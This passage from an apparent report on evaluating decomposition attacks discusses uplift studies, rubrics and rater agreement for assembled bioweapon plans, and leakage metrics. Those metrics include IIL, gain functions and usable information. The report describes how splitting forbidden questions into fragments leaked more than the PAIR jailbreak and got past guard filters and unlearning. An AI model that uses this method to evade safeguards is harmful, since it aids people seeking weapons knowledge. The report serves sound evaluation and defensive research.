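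Finally, 50 questions leave a wide margin of error. The standard error of a score of 41.6% could be as much as seven points, which gives a 95% interval from about 28% to 55%. Running the attack several times averages out the randomness in the models' replies but does not make up for having few questions. The difference between asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly and splitting the question is far too large to be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's uplift of 8 to 14 points over the weak model alone might be due to chance, unless a question-by-question comparison narrowed the error. The 3.7-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is too small to rank them. The cybersecurity set is so small that a single question is worth almost seven points.

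Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can also serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise, so its uplift roughly indicates how much a target model would help such a person. The estimate may be very rough, because in the tables above, replacing one weak model with another changed GPT-5's measured uplift from 37 points to zero, and a person differs from any of these models more than the models differ from each other. People can notice that an answer makes no sense and ask a follow-up question, which Qwen2.5-7B had no opportunity to do. They may also misread a correct answer that a model would have used properly.

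## Rating assembled plans

An evaluator can find out whether the rival's recipe works by making the drink. Evaluators can't test a plan for a biological attack that way, because carrying it out would be a crime and could kill people. Instead, they have people or models judge how likely the assembled plan is to work.

Even writing such a plan carries some risk. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students each completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that graders could not check whether the parts fitted together. Evaluators of decomposition attacks need that check because fragments answered separately may not fit.

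In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave small teams a fictional attacker's aims and resources and seven weeks to write a plan, then had raters score the whole plans. Neither study used decomposition attacks, since people questioned the models freely and wrote the plans or answers themselves, but the same rating methods apply to a plan that a recombiner has assembled.

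### The rubric

Raters work from a rubric, a written guide to what each score means. Mouton and colleagues used a nine-point scale on which 1 is a plan with catastrophic flaws and 9 is a flawless, fully achievable one. Scores of 1 to 3 are "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". A plan that scores 6 needs "minimal adjustment", but one that scores 7 needs "moderate adaptation", so a rater who judges a plan by how much work it still needs could mistake a problematic plan for a satisfactory one, or the reverse.

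Raters scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility separately. A single score would have required every rater to understand both subjects, and an expert in one might have taken the other half of the plan on trust.

OpenAI's rubrics were more detailed. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific based them on a model answer to each task and listed what an answer should contain. Graders gave up to ten points for accuracy, meaning that the answer included every key step, and up to ten for completeness, meaning that it included the details needed to carry out those steps. For the drink, a recipe that includes an acid would earn accuracy points, and one that also gives the type and amount would earn completeness points. Graders also gave a third score, for innovation, to credit workable approaches that the rubric writers had not anticipated.

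Scoring a plan against a list of points depends less on the rater's general impression than scoring it on a nine-point scale. But OpenAI withheld the tasks and rubrics because they contain dangerous information, so outsiders cannot check whether the rubrics reward the right things.

More recent rubrics also cover the model's contribution, or uplift. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, reports that panels of experts scored both uplift and feasibility on standardised rubrics. The two scores can differ, because a model may contribute a great deal to a plan that would still fail, or almost nothing to one that would work. According to the web summary *Section 2*, judges in a similar trial of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview found no plan that both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed.

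### Comparison plans

A plan's score doesn't show what the model added to it, so evaluators also need plans from similar people who worked without the model. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams of three people. One team had only the internet, and each of the others also had one of two language models. Every team had a limit of 80 hours per person. In OpenAI's study, a randomly chosen half of the experts and half of the students had GPT-4 as well as the internet.

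Comparison groups are often small. Mouton and colleagues had one internet-only team per scenario, and one of those teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario. That team had the lowest biology score of the four internet-only teams, which made both model-assisted teams in its scenario look better. In the chemical weapons trial for Claude Mythos 5, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. With three comparison plans, one that scores three points too low lowers the group's average by one point.

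In another Anthropic exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, each had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from disease. Graders estimated that the resulting plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

That range is an expert guess at the baseline, since no team did the same work without the model.

The natural comparison for a decomposition attack is a plan that the same recombiner writes from its own knowledge and public sources, with the same goal and the same amount of time. If the recombiner is a model, an evaluator can easily produce dozens of these plans, which is hardly possible with teams of experts.

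### Blinded raters

Raters who know which plans were made with a model's help may let their expectations of the model influence their scores. OpenAI therefore did not tell its human graders whether an answer came from someone with access to GPT-4. Mouton and colleagues do not mention blinding.

Blinding can fail if graders can tell from the text how it was produced. In OpenAI's study, answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details, so a grader might have guessed their source. The extra length also made the completeness scores harder to interpret, because people who search the internet don't always record everything they find. OpenAI could not tell whether people with GPT-4 had found more of the necessary details or had only written more of them down. Using a single recombiner to write every plan in the same style reduces this problem, but the recombiner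 may also repair mistakes or add its own knowledge.

Raters should also be independent of the people who wrote the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial in which the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. For Claude Mythos 5, outside experts graded the trial plans. However, the expert testers who wrote attack scenarios with the model graded their own scenarios and found them largely feasible. These self-assigned grades are weaker evidence, because the testers would probably have fixed any flaws they could see.

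### Resolving disagreement

Mouton and colleagues had four biology experts and four security experts rate each plan on their own subject, using a procedure known as the Delphi method:

1. Each expert scored the plans alone.
2. At a two-day meeting, the expert with the lowest score for a plan explained it first, followed by the expert with the highest.
3. The others added any points that nobody had raised.
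4. Everyone submitted a final score.

Hearing from the lowest scorer first helps because one expert may be the only person to notice a fatal error. If three raters give a recipe a 7 and the fourth gives it a 1 after noticing that it would burst the bottles, the average is 5.5. The other three may well lower their scores once the fourth explains the problem.

The meeting lowered scores by more than half a point on average. The study's highest score, 5.24, went to an additional team whose plan arrived late. Only four experts rated that plan, and they did not discuss it at the meeting. Subtracting half a point would lower its score to about 4.7, below the 5.11 of a plan that went through the whole procedure.

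To resolve disagreement, OpenAI had one expert score each answer, a second confirm the score, and a model then check it again. This takes less time than a meeting, but a second expert who sees the first score is less likely to give a different one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who score separately.

### Average scores and fatal errors

Averaging the scores for a plan's steps assumes that strength in one step can make up for weakness in another. Suppose the rival has two ten-step plans for making the drink, and a rater scores every step from 1 to 10. The polished plan scores 9 on nine steps and 1 on the other, which lists salt where the drink needs sugar. It averages 8.2 but fails to reproduce the drink. The rough plan scores 6 on every step, so its average is lower, but it is good enough to produce a passable copy.

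| Measure | Polished plan | Rough plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Geometric mean | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 6 |
| Fatal errors | 1 | 0 |
| Drinkable result | No | Yes |

The plan that doesn't work has the higher average score. It also has the higher geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of its ten scores), even though that measure gives more weight to low scores. Only the lowest score and the count of fatal errors rank the plans correctly.

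Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into one viability score by taking their geometric mean. They explain that a plan with 3 on both is more worrying than one with 5 and 1, and the geometric mean ranks them that way, at 3.0 and 2.2. But because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0, a completely unworkable half can't bring the score to zero. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3.0, the same as the plan with 3 on both.

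This affected the order of the real plans. One team's plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was 2.37. If the four biology experts gave whole-number scores, three of them must have given it a 1, meaning entirely unworkable. It still ranked above a plan that scored 2.25 for biology and 1.75 for operations, whose viability was 1.98. Ranking each plan by the lower of its two scores would have reversed their order.

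OpenAI's accuracy score handled fatal errors differently. A participant who missed a preliminary step received no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because the failure would have kept them from reaching those steps. The effect of such a rule depends on where the error occurs. If the polished plan adds the salt in step 3 and the later steps score zero, its average falls from 8.2 to 1.9. If it adds the salt in step 10, the drink is just as bad but the average stays at 8.2.

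The most direct way to rate an assembled plan is to count its fatal errors. Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview counted "critical failures" in the protocols that participants wrote. The web summary *Claude Mythos Preview* reports an average of 4.3 for participants using the model and 11.6 for those with only the internet. Participants using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.5 according to the summary and 6.6 according to *Section 2*, which also reports that nobody produced a complete protocol.

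The average number of fatal errors per plan doesn't show how many plans would work, because a plan with even one such error fails. If fatal errors occurred independently and at the same rate in every plan, an average of 4.3 would leave e^−4.3, or 1.4%, of plans without any, and an average of 11.6 would leave about one in 100,000. Both shares would be higher if errors clustered in the weaker plans. Evaluators should therefore report the share of plans with no fatal errors alongside the average.

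They should also record whether the attacker could find and correct each error, as the rival could after one sip of the salted drink.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Two careful experts may still disagree about whether a plan would work. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of plans to which they give the same label. Suppose two experts sort 100 copied recipes into workable and unworkable:

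| | Second expert: workable | Second expert: unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: workable | 2 | 4 |
| First expert: unworkable | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 recipes, which sounds impressive. But each calls only 6% of the recipes workable, so if they had handed out the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%, of them. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two raters, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

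κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ is (0.920 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The low value reflects a real problem, because the experts agreed on only two of the ten recipes that at least one of them called workable. If each expert had called half of the recipes workable and they had still agreed on 92, κ would be 0.84.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For these recipes it is also about 0.29. Its advantage is handling any number of raters, missing ratings and scores on a scale. On a nine-point scale, ordinary kappa counts scores of 7 and 8 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 8. Alpha can square the difference between scores, so that 1 and 8 count as 49 times as much disagreement as 7 and 8.

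Published trials rarely allow such a calculation. Mouton and colleagues report that their experts generally agreed on most plans before the meeting, and that discussion changed the scores only modestly, but they give no coefficient. None of the plans was satisfactory, and when most scores fall in a narrow range, raters can appear to agree even if they rank the plans differently. OpenAI gives no measure of agreement, and Anthropic describes the agreement about Claude Mythos 5 in words, reporting that Deloitte's panel reached conclusions consistent with those of the other expert testers.

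Any agreement coefficient should use the scores raters gave before they talked to each other, because agreement after a discussion partly reflects how persuasive the participants were.

Raters can agree strongly and still be wrong. Anthropic's chemical testers found that Claude Mythos 5 presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and the testers could tell which only by redoing the calculations. Two raters who only read such a plan could agree on a high score because neither had checked the figures.

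### Pairwise and absolute ratings

The trials above used absolute ratings, in which a rater scores each plan against a rubric. In a pairwise rating, the rater sees two plans for the same goal and chooses the better one. Choosing is often easier than deciding whether a plan deserves a 6 or a 7, and a rater's general strictness or leniency affects both plans equally.

Pairwise ratings are also more sensitive than absolute ratings when most plans are good. In the study by Liao and colleagues, they could still separate some of the stronger models even though absolute scores bunched near the maximum. But the better of two plans may fail, so a developer who has to decide whether a model exceeds some level of risk also needs an absolute rating.

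The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of plans. A rater can give absolute scores to 15 plans in 15 readings, but those plans form 105 pairs. Majority votes over pairs can also fail to produce a ranking, even if every rater is consistent, because the first plan can beat the second, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first.

A reasonable approach is to have raters check each plan separately for fatal errors, then rank the plans that have none by comparing them in pairs.

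### Human experts and model judges

Experts who can rate a plan for a biological attack are scarce and expensive, so evaluators have good reason to use model judges. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested a model that grades written instructions for common laboratory procedures. They concluded that its accuracy needs more rigorous study and named the order of steps as one difficulty in designing a rubric. Order matters especially in assembled plans, because a recombiner can put correct answers in the wrong sequence.

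Model judges seem to do better on narrow questions. Agreement was high on DeCompBench's checkpoints and when Fu and colleagues asked whether a reply fulfilled a known request, but much lower when Liao and colleagues asked which of two outputs was more useful overall. These studies differ in tasks and judges, but they give some reason to divide a rubric into specific questions, such as whether the recipe includes an acid and whether the quantities suit the same batch size.

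A judge can answer every narrow question correctly and still miss an error that none of them covers. An experienced human is most valuable for catching such errors. SecureBio's tests of a 2026 OpenAI model also include open-ended answers graded against a rubric, but they grade answers to single questions, so a high score would not show that the model's answers fit together as a plan.

Model judges may also make the same mistakes as the target model, and adding judges trained on similar text may only make the agreement look stronger. Human experts can make these mistakes too, but they are less likely to have learned them from the same text.

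An evaluator can check a model judge by having several experts separately rate a sample of plans, then comparing the judge's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with one another. If two experts reach a kappa of only 0.4, a judge that reaches 0.4 with each of them may be about as good as a third expert. A separate check for fatal errors is still useful, because a judge could match the experts on most plans and miss the few that contain such errors.

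### Whether a well-rated plan works

A rating is a prediction of how well a plan would work, and nobody intends to test that prediction. Mouton and colleagues assessed only planning, and they expected laboratory work to be harder. Anthropic reached a similar view of the chemical plans that people made with Claude Mythos 5. The plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physical assumptions and on increases in scale that the model could not work out.

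Evaluators could test the raters on harmless plans instead. Experts would rate protocols for ordinary laboratory work, other people would carry them out, and the evaluators would record how often the protocols with each score succeeded. Mouton and colleagues define a score of 8 as "likely to succeed", but if only 40% of the protocols with that score worked, evaluators would know not to read it that way. The results might not fully apply to weapons plans, since raters may have much less experience with the steps that make a weapon difficult to build.

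One small comparison suggests that good test scores may not show whether a model will finish a project. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. It also gave both models a harmless project, to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. In two attempts, Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and then none, after spending much of its time checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the difference reliably, and delivering a design doesn't show that the protein would work.

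The gap between partial progress and a finished result also appears when people do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The preregistered main endpoint was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

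In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A separate analysis divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

These results are consistent with each other. The ratio for the main endpoint is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or a substantial disadvantage. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The partial measures use more of the data, but they measure how far people got instead of whether they finished. Even the main endpoint does not measure completion of a whole project,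 because participants did the tasks separately and never joined them into one workflow.

Nobody in the trial rated written plans, so the trial cannot show how well such ratings predict success. But a rubric that gives points for each correct step resembles the trial's step-by-step analysis. An evaluator who used only that analysis would have reported a fairly consistent advantage for people with language models, without learning that about 19 in 20 of them never completed the core tasks.

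## Measuring what can be inferred from a set of answers

An attacker may learn something from the answers even without building anything or writing a plan. Suppose the drink's secret flavouring is lemon, lime, orange or grapefruit. Before asking any questions, the rival considers all four equally likely, so the rival's prior belief in each is a probability of 0.25. After reading the target model's answers, the rival assigns a probability of 0.85 to lime, the true flavour. This is the posterior belief, and information leakage measures how far the answers moved the rival from the prior to the posterior.

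Measuring belief can reveal some gains that counting correct answers, as Brown and colleagues did for uplift, would miss. A rival whose belief in lime rises from 0.30 to 0.95 may choose lime on a multiple-choice test both before and after the rise, so the test score stays the same. But the rival is now much more likely to spend money on limes.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues classify attackers by what they want from the target model. A security adversary wants a forbidden output. The evaluator specifies which outputs are forbidden for each input, and the attacker scores 1 for getting one of them and 0 otherwise. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question, whether or not the target model states it. This attacker collects answers and succeeds to the extent that together they raise belief in a forbidden answer.

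Most jailbreaks involve a security adversary, while decomposition attacks involve an inferential one. Security tests and inferential tests can give opposite results. For example, a model may be meant to keep a drink's lime flavour secret from a rival. If it describes the drink's colour, its acidity and the climate where the fruit grows, but never names the flavour, it passes a security test even though the rival may infer that the flavour is lime. If it names lime to a rival who was already certain of it, it fails the security test even though the rival learns nothing new.

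### From belief to a leakage score

For a question with one correct answer, the calculation needs only the probability the attacker assigns to that answer before the attack (p_before) and after it (p_after). The negative logarithm of each probability measures how surprised the attacker would be to learn the correct answer at that point. The surprise before the attack minus the surprise after it is log(p_after / p_before). For the rival who went from 0.25 to 0.85, this is 1.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

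The log ratio depends only on how many times larger the belief has become. An attacker who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 both score 2.20 nats, although one now nearly knows the answer and the other still has almost no idea. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by the final belief, and call the result impermissible information leakage, or IIL:

IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

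| Belief before | Belief after | Log ratio (nats) | IIL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.21 | 3.11 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 | −0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.22 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

The weighting separates the first pair by a factor of 100, but IIL still does not measure how much the attacker ends up knowing. An attacker who goes from 0.001 to 0.5 scores higher than one who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 because the starting point is so much lower, even though the first attacker is much less likely to be right.

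In the last three rows, an attacker whom the answers slightly mislead gets a negative score, but the score returns to zero as the attacker becomes more misled. The score is lowest when the attacker's belief in the correct answer has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. A rival who is now certain that the flavour isn't lime therefore scores the same as one who learned nothing. This may be acceptable to a developer, since neither rival can copy the drink, but it makes averages harder to interpret. If one question leaks completely and the answers to 15 others lower the attacker's belief in the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.10, the average IIL over the 16 questions is almost exactly zero.

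Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected IIL cannot be negative. The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs follow the rules of probability, so that the posteriors average to the prior, but this need not be true of a language model's beliefs.

### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues first used IIL in a 2024 preprint, on multiple-choice questions from WMDP. They kept only questions that a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The target model was Llama 3.1 70B. The same guard model screened its inputs and outputs, and a smaller program also checked the inputs for jailbreaks.

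The attacker used one of two small models, either Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, or Llama 3.1 8B, which did. Such a model assigns a probability to each answer option before it produces an answer, so an evaluator can read its beliefs directly. The researchers recorded these probabilities before and after the attack, and left out questions on which the attacker's model was nearly certain beforehand. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model repeatedly revises a prompt to another. An attack typically took six exchanges.

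The table gives the average IIL with its standard error, and the average number of times that the filters flagged something during one attack.

| Attack | Attacker's model | Biology IIL | Chemistry IIL | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
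| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

These averages are easier to understand as changes in belief. If an attacker's belief starts at 0.25 and the logarithms are natural, an IIL of 0.95 corresponds to a final belief of about 0.81, and an IIL of 0.43 to about 0.55. The conversion is rough because the attackers did not start at 0.25 on every question, and because averaging the scores is not the same as scoring the average belief. With base-2 logarithms, an IIL of 0.95 would correspond to a final belief of only 0.67.

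Decomposition leaked more than the PAIR jailbreak in all four comparisons. The p-values, each the probability of a difference at least that large if the two attacks were equally good, were 0.034 for Mistral and 0.0055 for Llama in biology, and 0.317 for Mistral and 0.0004 for Llama in chemistry. Mistral's chemistry result could therefore easily be due to chance. A standard correction for running four tests lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the two Llama results meet it. The evidence that decomposition beat PAIR is good with Llama as the attacker's model and suggestive with Mistral.

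Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it needs one reply that both passes the filters and answers the question clearly, whereas a decomposition attack can gain information from every reply. A score for single replies could not have tested this idea, because it doesn't measure what an attacker gains in total from six replies that each help a little.

In the version they published in 2025, Glukhov and colleagues enlarged the sets to 126 questions in biology and 283 in chemistry, added 335 in cybersecurity, and tested four target models with three attacker models. Decomposition again leaked more than PAIR. One target model had been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy on WMDP biology was 44.2%, compared with 81.9% for the original model, so a direct test of its knowledge would have suggested a large gain in safety, yet the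 attack remained effective against it. The answers to the fragments may have drawn on background knowledge that unlearning left mostly intact, since the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 82.4% to 76.0%.

### Two answers that leak nothing alone

Adding up the leakage from individual answers can completely fail to measure what the answers reveal together. Suppose the company wants two clerks to jointly keep a record of whether a drink contains lemon or lime, without either clerk knowing which. It tosses a coin and tells the first clerk the result. It tells the second clerk the same result if the flavour is lemon, and the opposite result if it is lime.

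| First clerk's answer | Second clerk's answer | Flavour |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Lemon |
| Heads | Tails | Lime |
| Tails | Heads | Lime |
| Tails | Tails | Lemon |

The flavour is the exclusive-or of the two answers, so it is lime if they differ and lemon if they match. A rival who questions only one clerk learns nothing, because heads is equally likely with either flavour. The rival's belief in the true flavour stays at 0.5, so the leakage is zero. A rival who questions both clerks becomes certain of the flavour, and the leakage is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An evaluator who scored each answer separately and added the scores would report zero leakage.

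Few real secrets divide so neatly, but weaker versions are common. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies groups of AI agents that each hold harmless records. One agent's records may link names to customer numbers, and another's may link customer numbers to devices bought. Only someone who questions both agents can find out what a named person bought.

### How leakage adds up

A safeguard may be able to guarantee that no single answer leaks more than some amount ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues give a theorem about what this implies for k answers:

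total leakage ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k

Each D is a dependency term. D₃, for example, is the information that the third answer and the first two give about each other once the secret is known. In the clerks' case, ε is zero, so kε is zero. But anyone who knows the flavour can work out one clerk's answer from the other's, so D₂ is ln 2. The bound is therefore ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, which is exactly the amount that leaks.

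The dependency terms disappear if the truth determines every answer, because someone who knows the truth learns nothing more about one answer from seeing another. In that case, five answers that each leak at most 0.1 nats leak at most 0.5 nats in total. They may leak much less, for example if a rival asks the same question five times and gets the same fact each time.

The bound holds if the calculation covers the attacker's belief in every possible answer. If it covers only forbidden answers, as IIL does, the true leakage can exceed the bound. Suppose lime is the only forbidden answer and the rival's belief in it is 0.1. The rival can ask two yes-or-no questions, and both answers are yes if the flavour is lime. If it is another flavour, only the first answer is yes with probability 4/9, only the second with probability 4/9, and neither with probability 1/9. One yes raises the belief in lime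 to 0.2, and one answer leaks 0.07 nats on average. Two yeses raise the belief to 1, and the two answers together leak 0.23 nats on average. The bound allows only 0.14, because D₂ is zero when the flavour is lime. The proof drops a term that is never negative in the full calculation but can be negative when the sum leaves out the permitted answers. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore apply the theorem to the full calculation.

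The theorem also assumes the questions are fixed in advance, but the attacker in the experiment could write a second batch after reading the replies to the first. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) describes the same difficulty for databases. The leakages add up if the database adds fresh, independent noise to each answer. But if the only protection is what the adversary doesn't know about the other entries, each answer may reduce that protection for the next, and the analysis is much harder when the adversary adapts the questions.

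### The cost of limiting leakage

In the preprint, Glukhov and colleagues also describe a safeguard that would keep the average leakage per answer within a limit, ε. It passes on the target model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply. The developer sets t to ε divided by the largest average leakage that any single question could cause. If that maximum is 0.5 nats and the limit is 0.1 nats, t is 0.2.

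The method withholds answers from ordinary users as often as from attackers. At t = 0.2, someone with an innocent reason for asking gets an answer one time in five. If the limit of 0.1 has to cover five answers together and leakages add up, t falls to 0.04, or one answer in 25. Empty replies must also reveal nothing, so the method gives them at random, because a model that refused only the important fragments would show the attacker which ones are important.

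### What other leakage measures count

IIL is one of several ways to score a change in belief. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, is the average amount by which the answers reduce entropy. Entropy is the average surprise across all the possibilities, so it measures overall uncertainty. The table compares mutual information with IIL for a rival who initially gives each of the four flavours a probability of 0.25, when the true flavour is lime.

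| Belief after the answers | Fall in entropy (nats) | IIL (nats) | Confidence in best guess | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime 0.85, others 0.05 each | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Lime 0.50, lemon 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 | Half the time |
| Lemon 0.85, others 0.05 each | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.85 | No |

Entropy falls by the same amount whether the rival becomes convinced of the right flavour or the wrong one. Glukhov and colleagues therefore leave permitted answers out of IIL, because a developer need not worry about an attacker who confidently believes something harmless.

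Entropy can rise even when the attacker learns something. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses such a case, and the same can happen with flavours. A rival gives lemon a probability of 7/8, and lime and orange 1/16 each, then learns that the flavour isn't lemon. The rival now gives lime and orange 1/2 each, so entropy has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, and the leakage, measured as the fall in entropy, is −0.33 bits. Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to using the attacker's belief both to choose an action and to judge it, when the evaluator should judge the action against the best available account of the truth. Measured against the knowledge that the flavour is lime or orange, the old belief has an average surprise of 4 bits and the new one 1 bit, so the leakage is 3 bits.

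*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) raises a different objection to mutual information. The number of bits that a theory reports as leaked should help to calculate how serious the threat is. Suppose the drink's sugar content is one of 256 equally likely values. The company's chemist gives the exact value if it is one of 32 round numbers, and otherwise says only that it isn't. The company's driver says only whether the value is in the upper or lower half of the range. The chemist reveals 1.17 bits on average and the driver 1 bit, so the two leaks are about equal by this measure. But a rival who makes one guess is right 12.9% of the time after talking to the chemist and 0.8% of the time after the driver.

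Smith therefore focuses on the probability that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. That probability was 0.4% before either conversation. The driver's conversation doubled it, and the chemist's multiplied it by 33. This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know, although an exact first guess is only one way an attacker can benefit.

### Turning leakage into an outcome

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the evaluator choose a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value to the attacker of guessing w when the truth is x. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain, and leakage is the increase in that expected gain after the attacker sees the answers. The function can assign value to a guess that is close to the truth, a correct guess about a part or property of the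 secret, or a correct guess within a set number of tries.

In the earlier sugar example, a partial refusal narrowed the possible range from 0–200 grams per litre to 90–110, and the drink tastes right within 5 grams of the true figure. A suitable gain function therefore gives 1 for a guess within 5 grams and 0 for any other. If every amount in the range is equally likely, the rival's best guess would succeed with probability 10/200, or 0.05, before the reply and 10/20, or 0.50, after it, so the leakage is 0.45.

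That figure is also the uplift, because the expected gain before the reply is the baseline and the expected gain after it is the success rate with the target model. If the rival can afford two batches, the gain function allows two guesses, and the leakage rises to 0.90.

As with uplift, the evaluator has to choose between a difference and a ratio. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, studies both. Like any ratio, the log ratio can make a tiny gain look large, so Glukhov and colleagues had to weight it. A plain difference in belief would have separated their pair just as well, with values of 0.8 and 0.008.

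Gain functions can also reproduce the scoring rules for finished tasks. A function that gives a gain only when all five recipe facts are right is all-or-nothing scoring, and one that gives a fifth of the gain for each correct fact is partial credit. Gain functions can also include losses from failure. Suppose the rival gains 1 by producing the right drink, loses 1 by producing the wrong one, and gains 0 by doing nothing. Production is then worthwhile only if the rival's belief in the recipe exceeds 0.5. Answers that raise the belief from 0.1 to 0.4 have an IIL of 0.55 nats, but the leakage is zero because the rival's decision and expected gain don't change. Answers that raise the belief to 0.9 increase the expected gain to 0.8.

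### Attackers with limited ability

Mutual information and the guessing measures assume an attacker who draws every conclusion that the answers support. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use a wartime example to show the problem with this assumption. Encrypted messages contain a great deal of information about an enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone who can't decrypt them learns nothing about the plans.

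Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. They find the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve without the evidence, then the lowest it can achieve with the evidence, and subtract:

usable information = H_V(secret) − H_V(secret given the answers)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it lets the observer use a message they couldn't use before.

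Usable information is a better measure than mutual information for most decomposition attacks, because the dangerous facts are often already public. An attacker with unlimited ability and a good library would have no uncertainty left, so no target model could leak anything to them. A real attacker may still gain a great deal from a model that finds the right passage and explains it. IIL is much like usable information with the family V reduced to one small language model.

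The measurement therefore also depends on the recombiner. Anyone who compares the two clerks' answers can work out the flavour. But neither answer on its own favours lemon or lime, so a recombiner that can only add up separate evidence from each clerk would do no better than chance, and its usable information is zero even with both answers.

Two recent papers extend the idea. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which measures how much information one source adds to another. An evaluator could use it to measure what a target model's answers add to the public handbook. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version that scores single cases, and the score is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. In a decomposition attack, a negative score would mean that the answers misled the recombiner.

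Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for data as complex as text. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error that depends on the sample size and the complexity of V, but the limit is useful only with a lot of data. If no belief falls below 0.01, the part of the limit that depends only on sample size is 3.8 nats for 35 questions and 0.23 nats for 10,000, at 90% confidence. By comparison, an attacker whose belief in the correct answer starts at 0.25 can gain at most 1.39 nats. The actual error is probably much smaller than these worst-case limits, but a leakage figure from a few dozen questions has no useful guarantee.

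### When nobody knows the forbidden answer

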